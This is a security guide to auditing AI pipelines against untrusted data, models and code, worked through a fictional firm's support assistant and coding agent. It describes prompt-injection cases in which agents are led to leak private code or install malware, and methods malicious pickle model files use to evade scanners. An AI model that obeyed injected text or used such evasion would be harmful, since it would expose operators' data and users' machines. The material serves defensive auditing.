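# Auditing AI pipelines that take in untrusted data, models and code

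## How outside text and files can take over an AI system

AI systems take in a lot of material that strangers can write. A company's assistant may read web pages and incoming email, and its model and the code that loads it may have come from a public download site. The programmers who maintain the assistant may use a second AI system that reads bug reports from anyone with an account. All of this is untrusted input, meaning any data, file or text that someone outside the control of the operator (the organisation that runs the system) can write or alter. A security audit of an AI pipeline examines what such input can make the system do.

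An AI pipeline is the chain of software that gathers data, obtains or trains a model, runs it and acts on its output. Most current pipelines are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Few organisations train their own from scratch, and most download a trained one from a model hub, a public service such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets. The downloaded files, called model artefacts, consist of the weights (the numbers that training produced), configuration, a tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, a chat template that arranges conversations, and sometimes program code. Pipelines also use software from package registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python.

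A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victim through a component the victim gets from someone else. Cyber security agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and other countries jointly issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which counts training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of the AI supply chain.

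An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in a loop, whereas a plain chatbot only replies with text. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as read a file, send an email or run a command. The model writes a request for a tool, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model picks its next step. Operators can add tools by connecting an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. They can also extend an agent by installing a skill or plugin, which is a package of instructions, often with code.

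*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, argues that an attack can make an agent do harm through a series of actions even when the agent had permission to take each one. Text that enters the agent's long-term memory today may also steer it weeks later.

Outside material can take control of an AI system in two ways. Conventional software can execute a file or setting that its users meant it only to read, and a language model can follow instructions in text that its operator meant it only to process.

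### Files that run

Software saves a model by writing objects from the computer's memory to a file. Loading the file, which programmers call deserialization, rebuilds those objects. In some formats, such as Python's built-in pickle format, the file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the loading software carries them out. Loading a pickle file from a stranger therefore amounts to running the stranger's program.

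An attacker can add code to a model package when saving it, or put the code in a script that runs after installation, and then post the package online. The code starts when somebody loads the model. According to the cyber security agencies' joint guidance, a model carrying malware may still perform as expected, which gives its user no reason to look further. The agencies also cite research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms, undetected by the platforms' security checks.

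Settings can have the same effect. A coding assistant's configuration file may list tool servers for the assistant to start. Anyone who can write to that file can then choose a program that will run on the developer's machine, even though the file looks like a list of preferences to the person who opens it.

For model weights, at least, one fix is a file format that can hold only numbers, which leaves the loading software nothing to execute. The agencies judge that such formats rarely have significant downsides. The format does not protect against any code that comes in the same download.

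### Text that commands

The second failure needs no executable file. It comes from the way a language model receives its input.

In an AI assistant for recruiters, for example, the operator's prompt (the standing text that sets out the assistant's job) might tell the model to score applicants against a list of requirements. When a recruiter asks for an assessment of one applicant, the assistant fetches that applicant's web page. A programmer sees the prompt, the request and the page as three separate items, each labelled with its role. Before the model processes them, the chat template joins them into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, which the software represents as numbers), with special tokens marking where each item begins or ends.

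| Stretch of the sequence | Who can write it | What the operator wants from it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing prompt with the scoring rules | The operator | Commands to follow |
| Request to assess one applicant | The recruiter | Commands, within the operator's limits |
| Text of the applicant's web page | The applicant, or anyone who can alter the page | Facts to weigh, and no commands |
| Marker that opens the reply | The software | A starting point for the model's answer |

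Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for its widely used model-loading library, explains that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". Two models built on the same base can use quite different markers.

An operating system protects a file with code that checks who is making a request and refuses anyone without permission, however the request is worded. A token sequence has no such check. The markers that separate the operator's instructions from outside text are also tokens, and a model gives weight to them only as far as training has made that likely. If an applicant's page contains an instruction, it reaches the model through the same channel as the operator's instructions.

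*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much weight models give to role markers. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for different roles, then trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which role it was registering. Because the wording was the same for every role, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. On real conversations, however, removing the markers hardly changed the classifiers' readings. Text that sounded like a given role registered as that role, even under a marker that contradicted it. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so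 the measurements come from models with public weights, and it is less clear whether the largest commercial models differ in degree.

The finding also affects how to interpret a model's good behaviour. A model may ignore a hostile sentence because it identifies the sentence as outside text, or because the sentence resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on resemblance, which gives little protection against an attack phrased in a new way.

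### From a translation prank to a class of attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the request and write something silly, and GPT-3 did so even when the request warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and explained that the problem mattered because developers were already building products by adding their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

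In Goodside's examples, the attacker types directly into the system and can often embarrass only its operator. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when someone other than the user supplies the text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, without interacting with the system directly. The victim is then a user who made an ordinary request.

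Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat and against code-completion tools, as well as on test applications of their own. Text on a web page that a human visitor could not see still influenced Bing Chat when it read the page. Their list of ways in is broad:

- public pages and social media posts that a search is likely to return
- emails to someone whose assistant reads the inbox
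- code in public repositories that a completion tool takes in
- snippets that users copy from a website and paste into a chat themselves
- images, for models that accept them

They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which could still sound exaggerated in 2023. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the security firm Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

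### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a well-understood attack on websites. Programs use SQL to query databases. A careless program builds a query by adding whatever a visitor types in the username box to the end of a fixed command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can end the intended command early and add another, such as one that deletes a table.

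Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the username separately. The database treats the username as a value to look up, so it can't run as a command, whatever characters it contains.

Willison at first hoped for an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a model with two slots, but injected text in the data slot still worked on it because the model did not process the two slots separately. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his post saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

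David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the comparison with SQL injection misleads experienced security staff because it suggests that the same kind of fix will work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he explains that a database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so a defence can enforce a difference that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train it to favour instructions, or mark which passages are data, but he argues that the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish between the two, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

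He prefers to class the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges can trick into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the operator can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

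Training keeps making agents better at resisting prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which newly trained agents, built on small models, let through less than half a percent of off-the-shelf injections on a public test. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had picked for being hard to defend. These are good results for a defence, but an attacker who can keep trying may still get through, whereas a parameterised query holds for every input, including those nobody has thought of.

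David C's argument, however, is only about the model. Ordinary code around the model can still block an action with complete reliability, just as a database can treat a username as data and never run it as a command.

### How each failure opens the way to the other

An agent that can run commands can install software, so injected text can lead it to install malware. In October 2026 the firm Forever Security claimed to have caught a case on a customer's computer in which a planted text file, written to look like engineering notes, contained instructions for coding agents to install a malicious npm package, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Malicious code can also feed injected text to an agent. The malicious packages described in SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* set up a rogue MCP server whose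 text contained instructions for coding assistants to hand over passwords and keys. In February 2026 an attacker exploited a weakness in the bot that sorted bug reports for the coding tool Cline, then published a release of Cline that installed a different agent on developers' machines, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

A team that checks files for malware but leaves prompts to someone else will miss chains like these. The balance between the two failures also varies by type of component. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on an analysis of 542,207 open-source components by Ox Security, a vendor, between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained text meant to steer an agent and 16% ran code on installation or import. Among flagged skills, the shares were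 26% and zero. These figures cover only what one company's methods flagged, so they are weak evidence of how common bad skills are, but they suggest that a scanner looking only for malicious code would miss many of them.

### What an audit adds

A scan runs a program over files or machines and lists whatever matches known signs of security problems. In a penetration test, people attack the system for an agreed period and report how far they got. An audit begins with a security claim precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. The auditor gathers evidence for and against the claim, some of it from scans and penetration tests, and concludes that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is inconclusive.

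To check the claim "we run the code we reviewed", an auditor has to compare the published package with its source, because the two can differ. The Hacker News (2026) reported that codexui-android, an npm package with over 29,000 downloads a week, had a clean public source repository, while the published package sent users' login tokens to an attacker. A scan of the repository would have found nothing. Checking the package's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, would not have helped either, because a match proves only that the download is the same file the publisher released.

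A lack of alerts from monitoring tools is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Denying the Worm* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, looked for ways to detect 14 behaviours of the Sandworm_Mode packages. Nine could produce a signal, and only two produced a signal reliable enough to show customers as an alert. Much of the rest looked the same as developers' tools doing their normal work.

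Auditors sometimes cannot get the evidence they need. According to Ox Security, 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer cannot verify the code. The correct verdict in such cases is "not established", which is more informative for the operator than a clean scan would be.

The wording of the claim matters most with prompt injection. Failed attacks cannot prove that an assistant is immune, no matter how many there are, and David C warns buyers about products whose makers say they can "stop" the attack. The operator of the recruiter's assistant could claim that it has no tool for sending email and no access to other applicants' files. An auditor can check this against the assistant's permissions, and the result does not depend on what an applicant has written on a web page.

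## Listing what comes in, what interprets it and what it can reach

An audit of an AI pipeline begins with a table that has one row for every untrusted input. Each row records who can write the input, which program interprets it, what that program has permission to do, and where its output goes.

The interpreter needs its own column because the same text can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another. A text editor only displays a sentence from a bug report, but a language model may follow it as an instruction, and a shell, the program that runs typed commands, will try to execute it if another program passes it on. Outside material also reaches parsers, which split a file into parts according to its format, and deserializers, which rebuild stored objects. Template engines fill the gaps in a prepared text and can also evaluate small expressions.

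### How to fill in a row

1. List every file, message and connection that brings outside material in. Configuration files and network logs are better places to look than an architecture diagram, which shows the system as its designers planned it.
2. For each input, find the person with the least access who can still change it. For bug reports on a public code repository, that is anyone with an account, even though the repository belongs to the company.
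3. Follow the input to every program that interprets it. Use a separate row where two interpreters have different permissions.
4. Look up the account and credentials that the interpreter uses, and write down everything they allow.
5. Follow the output. If another program reads it, that program needs a row too.

An input should have a row even if its author is reputable. *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for programmers on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, classifies an input as untrustworthy if it comes from an untrustworthy source or has a complicated format, because complicated formats are hard to parse without mistakes.

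The fourth step takes the most care. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The auditor therefore lists what the credential allows next to what the task requires. Any excess access is already a finding, because it breaks the principle of least privilege, which gives a component only the access its task requires.

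### The table for an example firm

Larkfield, a fictional company, sells invoicing software and has a support assistant that answers customers' questions. To make the assistant, Larkfield downloaded a model from a hub and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a public dataset of customer-service conversations. The training server also stores real conversations with customers, which Larkfield uses to test the fine-tuned model.

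Larkfield's programmers use a coding agent built on a commercial model. The code for one part of the product, a tool for importing old invoices, is in a public repository, where anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or request). The agent reads each new issue, tries to reproduce the fault and opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code). An employee must approve the change before it takes effect. The agent runs on the build server, the computer that assembles and publishes Larkfield's software.

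The agent has one plugin, from an outside developer, with instructions for testing and a script that runs the tests. It also has one MCP server, which lets it open pull requests and read issues and all of Larkfield's repositories. The publisher runs the server on its own machines.

| Rank | Input | Who can write it | What interprets it | What the interpreter can reach | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
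| 1 | Public issues | Anyone with an account | The agent's model | A shell on the build server, and all repositories, through its tools | Shell commands and public pull requests |
| 2 | The plugin | Its developer, or anyone who takes over the developer's account | The agent's model reads the instructions, and the shell runs the script | Everything on the build server that the agent's account can use | Files on the build server, and any website |
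| 3 | Replies from the MCP server | Its publisher, and the authors of any text it passes on | The agent's model | The same as for public issues | Shell commands and public pull requests |
| 4 | Files of the hub model | The model's publisher, or anyone who takes over its account | The model-loading library | The training server, including customers' conversations | The support assistant, and any website |
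| 5 | Records in the public dataset | The dataset's contributors | A parser, then the training program | The training server for the parser, and the model's weights for the training program | The assistant's answers to every customer |
| 6 | Customers' questions | Any customer | The fine-tuned model | Public help pages, with no tools | A reply to the customer who asked |

The ranking depends on how easily an attacker can write the input and the worst that its interpreter could do. Public issues rank highest on both because anyone with a free account can write one and the agent that reads it can run commands. An attacker would have to take over a developer's account to change the plugin, but the script would then run without the attacker having to manipulate a model. The MCP server's publisher holds a credential for Larkfield's private code, so a break-in at the publisher could expose that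 code even if the agent worked as intended. The MCP server ranks below the plugin because it can't run commands on the build server by itself.

Customers can write anything to the assistant, but their questions rank last because it has no tools and replies only to the person who asked. If Larkfield later allowed the assistant to issue refunds, the rows for customer questions and the dataset would both move up. The ranking is a judgement that has to be made again whenever somebody adds a tool or a credential.

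### The lethal trifecta

A table with one row per input can hide a danger that comes from several permissions together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a short test for one such danger, the theft of data. An agent is exposed if it has all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image through which an attacker could reach the model
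- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out

Larkfield's agent has all of them. It can read private repositories, it reads issues from strangers, and it opens pull requests that anyone can see. An attacker could file an issue that asks the agent to look something up in a private repository and include it in the proposed fix. Willison describes a real case with the same combination, in which GitHub's MCP server could read public issues and private repositories and create pull requests that exposed the private material.

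The test applies to everything the agent can do in a session with all its tools combined. Even if the plugin and the MCP server were each sound, Larkfield would still have created the dangerous combination by installing both. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial assistants in which researchers had found this kind of weakness. The vendors fixed almost all of these weaknesses promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, but no vendor can do that for a customer who assembles the combination from separate parts.

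Closing the route is hard because a tool that can make a web request can send data out inside the address it requests, even if it only loads an image. A link that the agent shows to a user can also send data out if the user clicks it. If Larkfield stopped its agent from opening pull requests, the agent could still use the shell to contact any website. An auditor who writes "no external communication" in the table needs evidence that the network blocks every connection the task doesn't need.

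### The Agents Rule of Two

Theft is only one of the things an attacker might want. Larkfield's agent could also delete files or alter the product. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test and widens it to cover such actions. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
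- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a database record or a booking. If a task needs all three properties, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, reports that the name comes from Chromium's guideline, which allows browser code to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

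Larkfield's agent has properties A, B and C. Having an employee approve changes doesn't fix that, because the approval comes after the pull request is public and doesn't cover shell commands. Larkfield can make the agent comply with the rule by removing any one of the three properties, though each removal has a different drawback.

| Property removed | Change to the agent | What Larkfield gives up |
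|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only material that employees wrote or checked | Automatic work on issues from the public |
| B | It works in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on a copy of the public code, with no private repositories or useful credentials | Fixes that depend on private code |
| C | It has no shell or network access, and writes a draft for an employee to review before anything is posted | Running tests, and proposing fixes without waiting for an employee |

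Meta gives a worked example for each pair, and its example for B and C is an internal coding agent that filters every source in its context by author. To remove A in the same way, Larkfield would have to filter the plugin and the MCP server's replies as well as the issues. Removing B seems the least disruptive option, because the agent could still read public issues and run tests, and most faults in a public import tool should be reproducible from public code.

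The rule also allows an agent to switch from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C to use the internet, then gains B after losing the ability to communicate. At Larkfield, the agent would reproduce a fault in the sandbox and be disconnected before it reads private code. The issue's text remains in the model's context after the switch, so the agent must stay disconnected, and unable to change anything important, until the session ends.

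### A pair that can still do harm

Willison welcomed the rule because his own test covers only stolen data, but in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) he objected to one of the pairs of properties it permits. Meta's diagram labelled every overlap of two properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs combined with the ability to change state. He argued that an agent with that pair can cause harm even without access to private systems or data.

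Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't affect its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on a correct list of sensitive systems. Suppose Larkfield took away the agent's access to private repositories and let it change the public code without approval. Customers install the import tool from that code, so a stranger's issue could lead to malicious code on their computers. The public repository is therefore a sensitive system even though everyone can read it, and the agent still has all three properties. A team that read B as "private data" would miss this and pass the agent. Before agreeing that B is absent, an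 auditor should ask what depends on each thing the agent can change.

The other pairs also leave risks. An agent with A and B can mislead the employee who reads its draft, and Meta says the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in a response or a user who confirms a warning without reading it. Neither test covers much of the risk from Larkfield's training data, because a model trained on poisoned records may misbehave even in a session that contains no outside text. Passing the tests is a minimum for the agent's rows of the table, and the rows for the model and dataset need separate checks.

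### What a bill of materials records

Larkfield may already have part of its inventory in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a structured list of the components in a piece of software and the relationships between them. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and datasets. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency argued in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

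CycloneDX is one of the standard formats. Its *AI Models and Model Cards* lists a field for ancestors, which identifies the component a model derives from, and another for a model card. According to HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, which documents version 1.7, the card describes intended uses and limitations, and typically training parameters, training datasets and performance measurements. Larkfield's file would list the hub model as the ancestor of its fine-tuned model. The standard allows model cards only for machine-learning models, so the plugin and the MCP server would need ordinary component entries.

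SPDX 3, a standard from the Linux Foundation, has separate profiles for AI software and datasets. The AI profile has fields for the model's type, training method and known limitations. The dataset profile includes fields for the dataset's size, collection method and known biases.

The formats define where information goes, and government bodies have begun to recommend what the list should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements in seven clusters, which cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The model elements include a producer, a version, a licence and a cryptographic hash. The system elements include a description of how data flows between components, including outside services. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) adds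 that the guidance covers the provenance of datasets and controls against prompt injection. These elements supplement the ordinary software list. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) describes an updated baseline for that list, which also applies to AI software.

An auditor can use some of the G7's less prominent elements to judge how far to trust a list. One names the organisation that wrote the list, which may not be the organisation that made the component. Another records whether the list was generated before, during or after the build, which matters because a list made from source code may not match the finished package. If a producer supplies no version number, the G7 group says the list should mark it as unknown. The auditor should copy that "unknown" into the findings, because Larkfield cannot show that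 it runs the model it tested if nobody knows which version it has.

A bill of materials mainly lists components that somebody chose to include. Incoming data, such as an issue filed by a stranger or a customer's question, is not a component. The G7 elements for models and for the system as a whole include the data flow, but have no entry for who can write to its source or what the program receiving the data has permission to do. Public issues are at the top of Larkfield's ranking because of its columns for those two facts.

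OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of the non-profit foundation's security guide, comes closer to what an audit of agents needs. It recommends a separate bill of materials for each agent, listing model versions, MCP servers, skills, plugins, libraries and configuration files. OWASP also acknowledges that these records depend on suppliers making accurate and complete claims. An auditor can't tell from the file alone whether a dataset's stated origin is true.

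### Checking the list against government guidance

A finished table can still have gaps, because people tend to list the inputs they already worry about. The joint guidance on AI supply chains provides an independent list to check it against. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published the original edition in October 2025, and TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* dates an update to March 2026. In their edition, New Zealand's NCSC and its partners tell organisations to require and maintain both an AI bill of materials and a software one, while the original included only the software one.

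The guidance names six components and attaches a key question to each risk. Larkfield's table already has rows for two of the components, data and models. The other four expose gaps:

- Software: the table has no row for the libraries that load the model and run the agent, or for the packages those libraries install. The guidance mentions an AI library whose compromise in 2024 led users to install cryptocurrency-mining malware.
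- Infrastructure: the training and build servers appear only as things an attacker could reach. The auditor should add whatever updates and configures them.
- Hardware: the training server's AI chips need drivers and firmware, which come from outside and run with high privileges.
- Third-party services: the MCP server has a row, but the company that supplies the agent's commercial model does not. Private code passes through that company's machines whenever the agent reads it. The guidance tells organisations to confirm which AI vendors can access their data and how they use it.

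The six headings cover things an organisation obtains for its system, so public issues don't fit neatly under any of them. The guidance says that language models and agents may have their own security concerns and refers readers to more specific advice. An auditor can use the headings to find missing rows, but a table that covers all six may still be incomplete.

### Inputs that inventories miss

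The inputs most likely to be missing from both a table and a bill of materials are those that arrive inside something else, such as the files in a model download. OWASP notes that a change to any file the model needs in order to run could introduce malicious behaviour. One such file is the chat template. A template engine processes it for every conversation, and it can add its own text to the prompt, which the model then interprets. The template therefore has two interpreters and needs a row for each. At Larkfield, a single entry called "hub model" would hide both interpreters.

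An MCP server explains its tools to the model through tool descriptions. The model reads them to decide which tool to use, so they can influence it before it calls any. Larkfield's server runs on the publisher's machines, so the publisher could change a description without Larkfield installing anything. The auditor should save the descriptions as the model receives them, because those in the published documentation may differ.

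Strangers can often choose part of the wording of an error message, even though it appears to come from the company's own software. If an issue includes a sample invoice that makes the import tool fail, the tool may quote a line from the invoice in its error message, which the agent reads to find out what went wrong. A filter that checked only the text of the issue would miss that line. Error messages belong next to public issues at the top of Larkfield's ranking because the same people can put text in both and the same model reads both.

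Many repositories also contain an instruction file for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md, with advice on how to build and test the project. Agents treat the file as guidance from the team. Anyone whose pull request is approved can change it, and an agent that reviews a stranger's pull request may load the stranger's version of the file before anyone has approved it. Larkfield's agent can edit the file too, so one successful injection could leave instructions for every later session. OWASP recommends keeping agent configuration under version control, restricting who can edit it and checking it again when the agent runs.

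Finally, a public dataset comes with settings that tell the loading software which files to read and how. The settings need a separate row from the records because the loading software acts on them with the training server's permissions before training begins. If the settings contain web addresses, the software may fetch whatever is there. The records can also be web addresses. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, a collection of links to images, where the content behind a link can change after the dataset is published. For a dataset like that, the "who can write it" column has to include everyone who controls a linked address on the day Larkfield downloads the data.

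## Checking a model file before it is loaded

The risk that the files of Larkfield's hub model pose to the training server, and to the customers' conversations on it, depends mainly on the files' format. Pickle is the most dangerous common format, and many popular models still use it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained pickle files in March 2025. About 21% offered their models only as pickles.

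A file's format isn't always clear from its name. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, normally saves a zip archive containing a pickle, under a name that ends in .bin, .pt or .pth. A repository whose weights are in a safe format may also contain a pickle. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of well-known language models that came with an extra pickle file of training settings.

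### How a pickle file runs

A pickle file is a program for a simple interpreter inside Python. The interpreter keeps its working values on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. Most instructions put a plain value, such as a number or a piece of text, on the stack. Another instruction looks up a function by name, in any Python module on the computer, and puts it on the stack. A call instruction then takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function and puts the result in their place. At the end, the interpreter returns the top item as the loaded object.

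The file in this example is harmless. It calls `print`, the Python function that displays text on the screen.

| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look up `print` | Finds the function in Python's standard modules | `print` |
| Add "hello" | Puts the text on the stack | `print`, "hello" |
| Pack the arguments | Wraps the text in a list of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
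| Call | Runs `print`, and the word appears on the screen | An empty result |
| Stop | Returns the top item | Nothing |

Someone who loads this file expecting a model gets an empty result, but the word has already appeared. A malicious file can use the same five steps with a different function, such as one that passes text to the shell, because the interpreter does not require the function to be related to restoring an object.

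An auditor can't treat every function call in a pickle file as an attack, because legitimate files need them too. When programmers define a new type of object, they can specify which function should rebuild it, and pickle writes that function's name and arguments into the file. The function might, for example, assemble a tensor (a grid of numbers) from stored weights. The number of functions a legitimate model needs varies with the library that made it. In Kellas and colleagues' sample, 76 models from a library for comparing sentences called only two different functions between them, while 51 from the image-recognition library YOLOv11 called eleven.

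### What scanners miss

A scanner lists a pickle's instructions without running them, picks out the functions the file looks up and compares them with a denylist of dangerous ones. Picklescan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, also has a list of safe functions. It shows users any function on neither list and leaves them to judge whether it is safe.

A scanner that compares function names does not check what a function is used for. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) gives the example of `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can use it, but Hugging Face's own library also uses it in the training-settings files it saves automatically. A scanner that flags `getattr` raises false alarms on all those files, and one that ignores it may miss an attack.

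No denylist is complete, because ordinary libraries contain functions that call dangerous ones internally. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found 133 such functions that an attacker could exploit, and 89% of these got past the best scanner they tested. Lists of permitted functions can also be bypassed. *ShadowPickle* (2026) describes how a malicious file can put its own code under a name that the scanner permits.

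Scanners can also fail because they read a file differently from the software that loads it. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that had evaded the site's scanner, Picklescan, through a technique the company named "nullifAI". Each model's pickle file began with code that would give an attacker remote control of the computer, and contained an error shortly after that code. Python runs the instructions in a pickle file as it reads them, so the malicious code would run before Python reached the error. Picklescan first checked whether the file was valid, and stopped at the error without reporting the dangerous functions.

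ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle that wrote text to disk. Picklescan flagged the intact file. After the researchers inserted one byte near the end, picklescan reported only an error, but loading the file still wrote the text. The two models looked more like a test of the method than a campaign, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open their unusual compression format. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report and changed picklescan to find threats in broken files.

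More mismatches turned up later that year. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), published in December, describes three flaws in picklescan that its maintainers had fixed in September, in version 0.0.31:

- Picklescan chose how to read a file by its extension, while PyTorch goes by the contents.
- An archive with a wrong checksum (a number for detecting damage) stopped the scanner but not PyTorch.
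- Picklescan matched module names exactly, so it gave a part of a dangerous module the milder label "suspicious".

JFrog sells its own scanning service, but the maintainers' fixes support its account. JFrog's advice to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason follows from the first two flaws. An audit should check how Larkfield's download script handles a scanner error, because a script that looks only for the word "infected" will accept a file whose scan failed.

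In a study that appeared at USENIX Security in August 2026, Liu and colleagues systematically traced how frameworks' ordinary loading functions end up passing data to pickle, often after unpacking an archive or decompressing a file. They found 22 such paths in five frameworks (NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo) and report that 19 were "entirely missed by existing scanners". Their 2025 preprint gives results for four scanners, the best of which covered the other three paths, some only partly. They chose an attack that scanners easily recognise in a plain pickle, so the misses show that the scanners failed to find or open the pickle.

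The preprint tested a version of picklescan that predates JFrog's fixes, and vendors have since closed some of the paths. Keras fixed one in version 3.9.0, and Protect AI updated its scanner. Other paths may stay open for a long time. NVIDIA, which maintains NeMo, postponed fixing one because any fix would have made the application unusable, and the maintainers of TorchServe, which serves PyTorch models, consider theirs an intended feature. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of files the scanner managed to open and read, as well as the list of alerts.

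Running several scanners has limited benefit because some attacks work against all of them. Liu and colleagues also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which worked against all four scanners. In a research paper for the SANS Technology Institute, Nice (2026) compared tools on another collection of models and concluded that relying on any single one for pass-or-fail decisions is brittle.

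### Loaders that refuse unknown functions

Software can also load a pickle but block calls to any function not on a short list of permitted ones. PyTorch's weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, does this with a fixed list. If a malicious file needs any other function, loading fails with an error, even if no scanner recognizes that function.

Legitimate files can trigger the same error. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 15.4% had at least one file that the mode would reject. In a separate test on 252 legitimate models, it rejected 95, or 37.7%. All 95 came from four libraries (flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11), and every model from the other twelve loaded. A firm choosing a model can therefore predict whether it will load much better from the library that made it than from the overall percentage.

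Weights-only mode has also had a serious flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier a file could run commands even with the mode on. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. According to Kodem's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe, so careful users were exposed as well. An auditor needs to record the PyTorch version along with the setting.

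The setting in Larkfield's own code may not take effect. Flair and NeMo both switch the protection off internally so that their models will load. The auditor can test this by putting the harmless `print` file in place of the weights on a spare machine and loading it through Larkfield's normal code. If "hello" appears, the pipeline calls functions chosen by whoever made the file, even if it reports an error afterwards. If it doesn't, the auditor should read the error message, since the library may have stopped for an unrelated reason before it reached the pickle.

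PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, is meant to reject fewer legitimate files by making a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions a model of a given type needs. This analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library. When a file refers to a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy and raises an error only if something tries to use it. More files load this way because many refer to functions that the finished model never needs.

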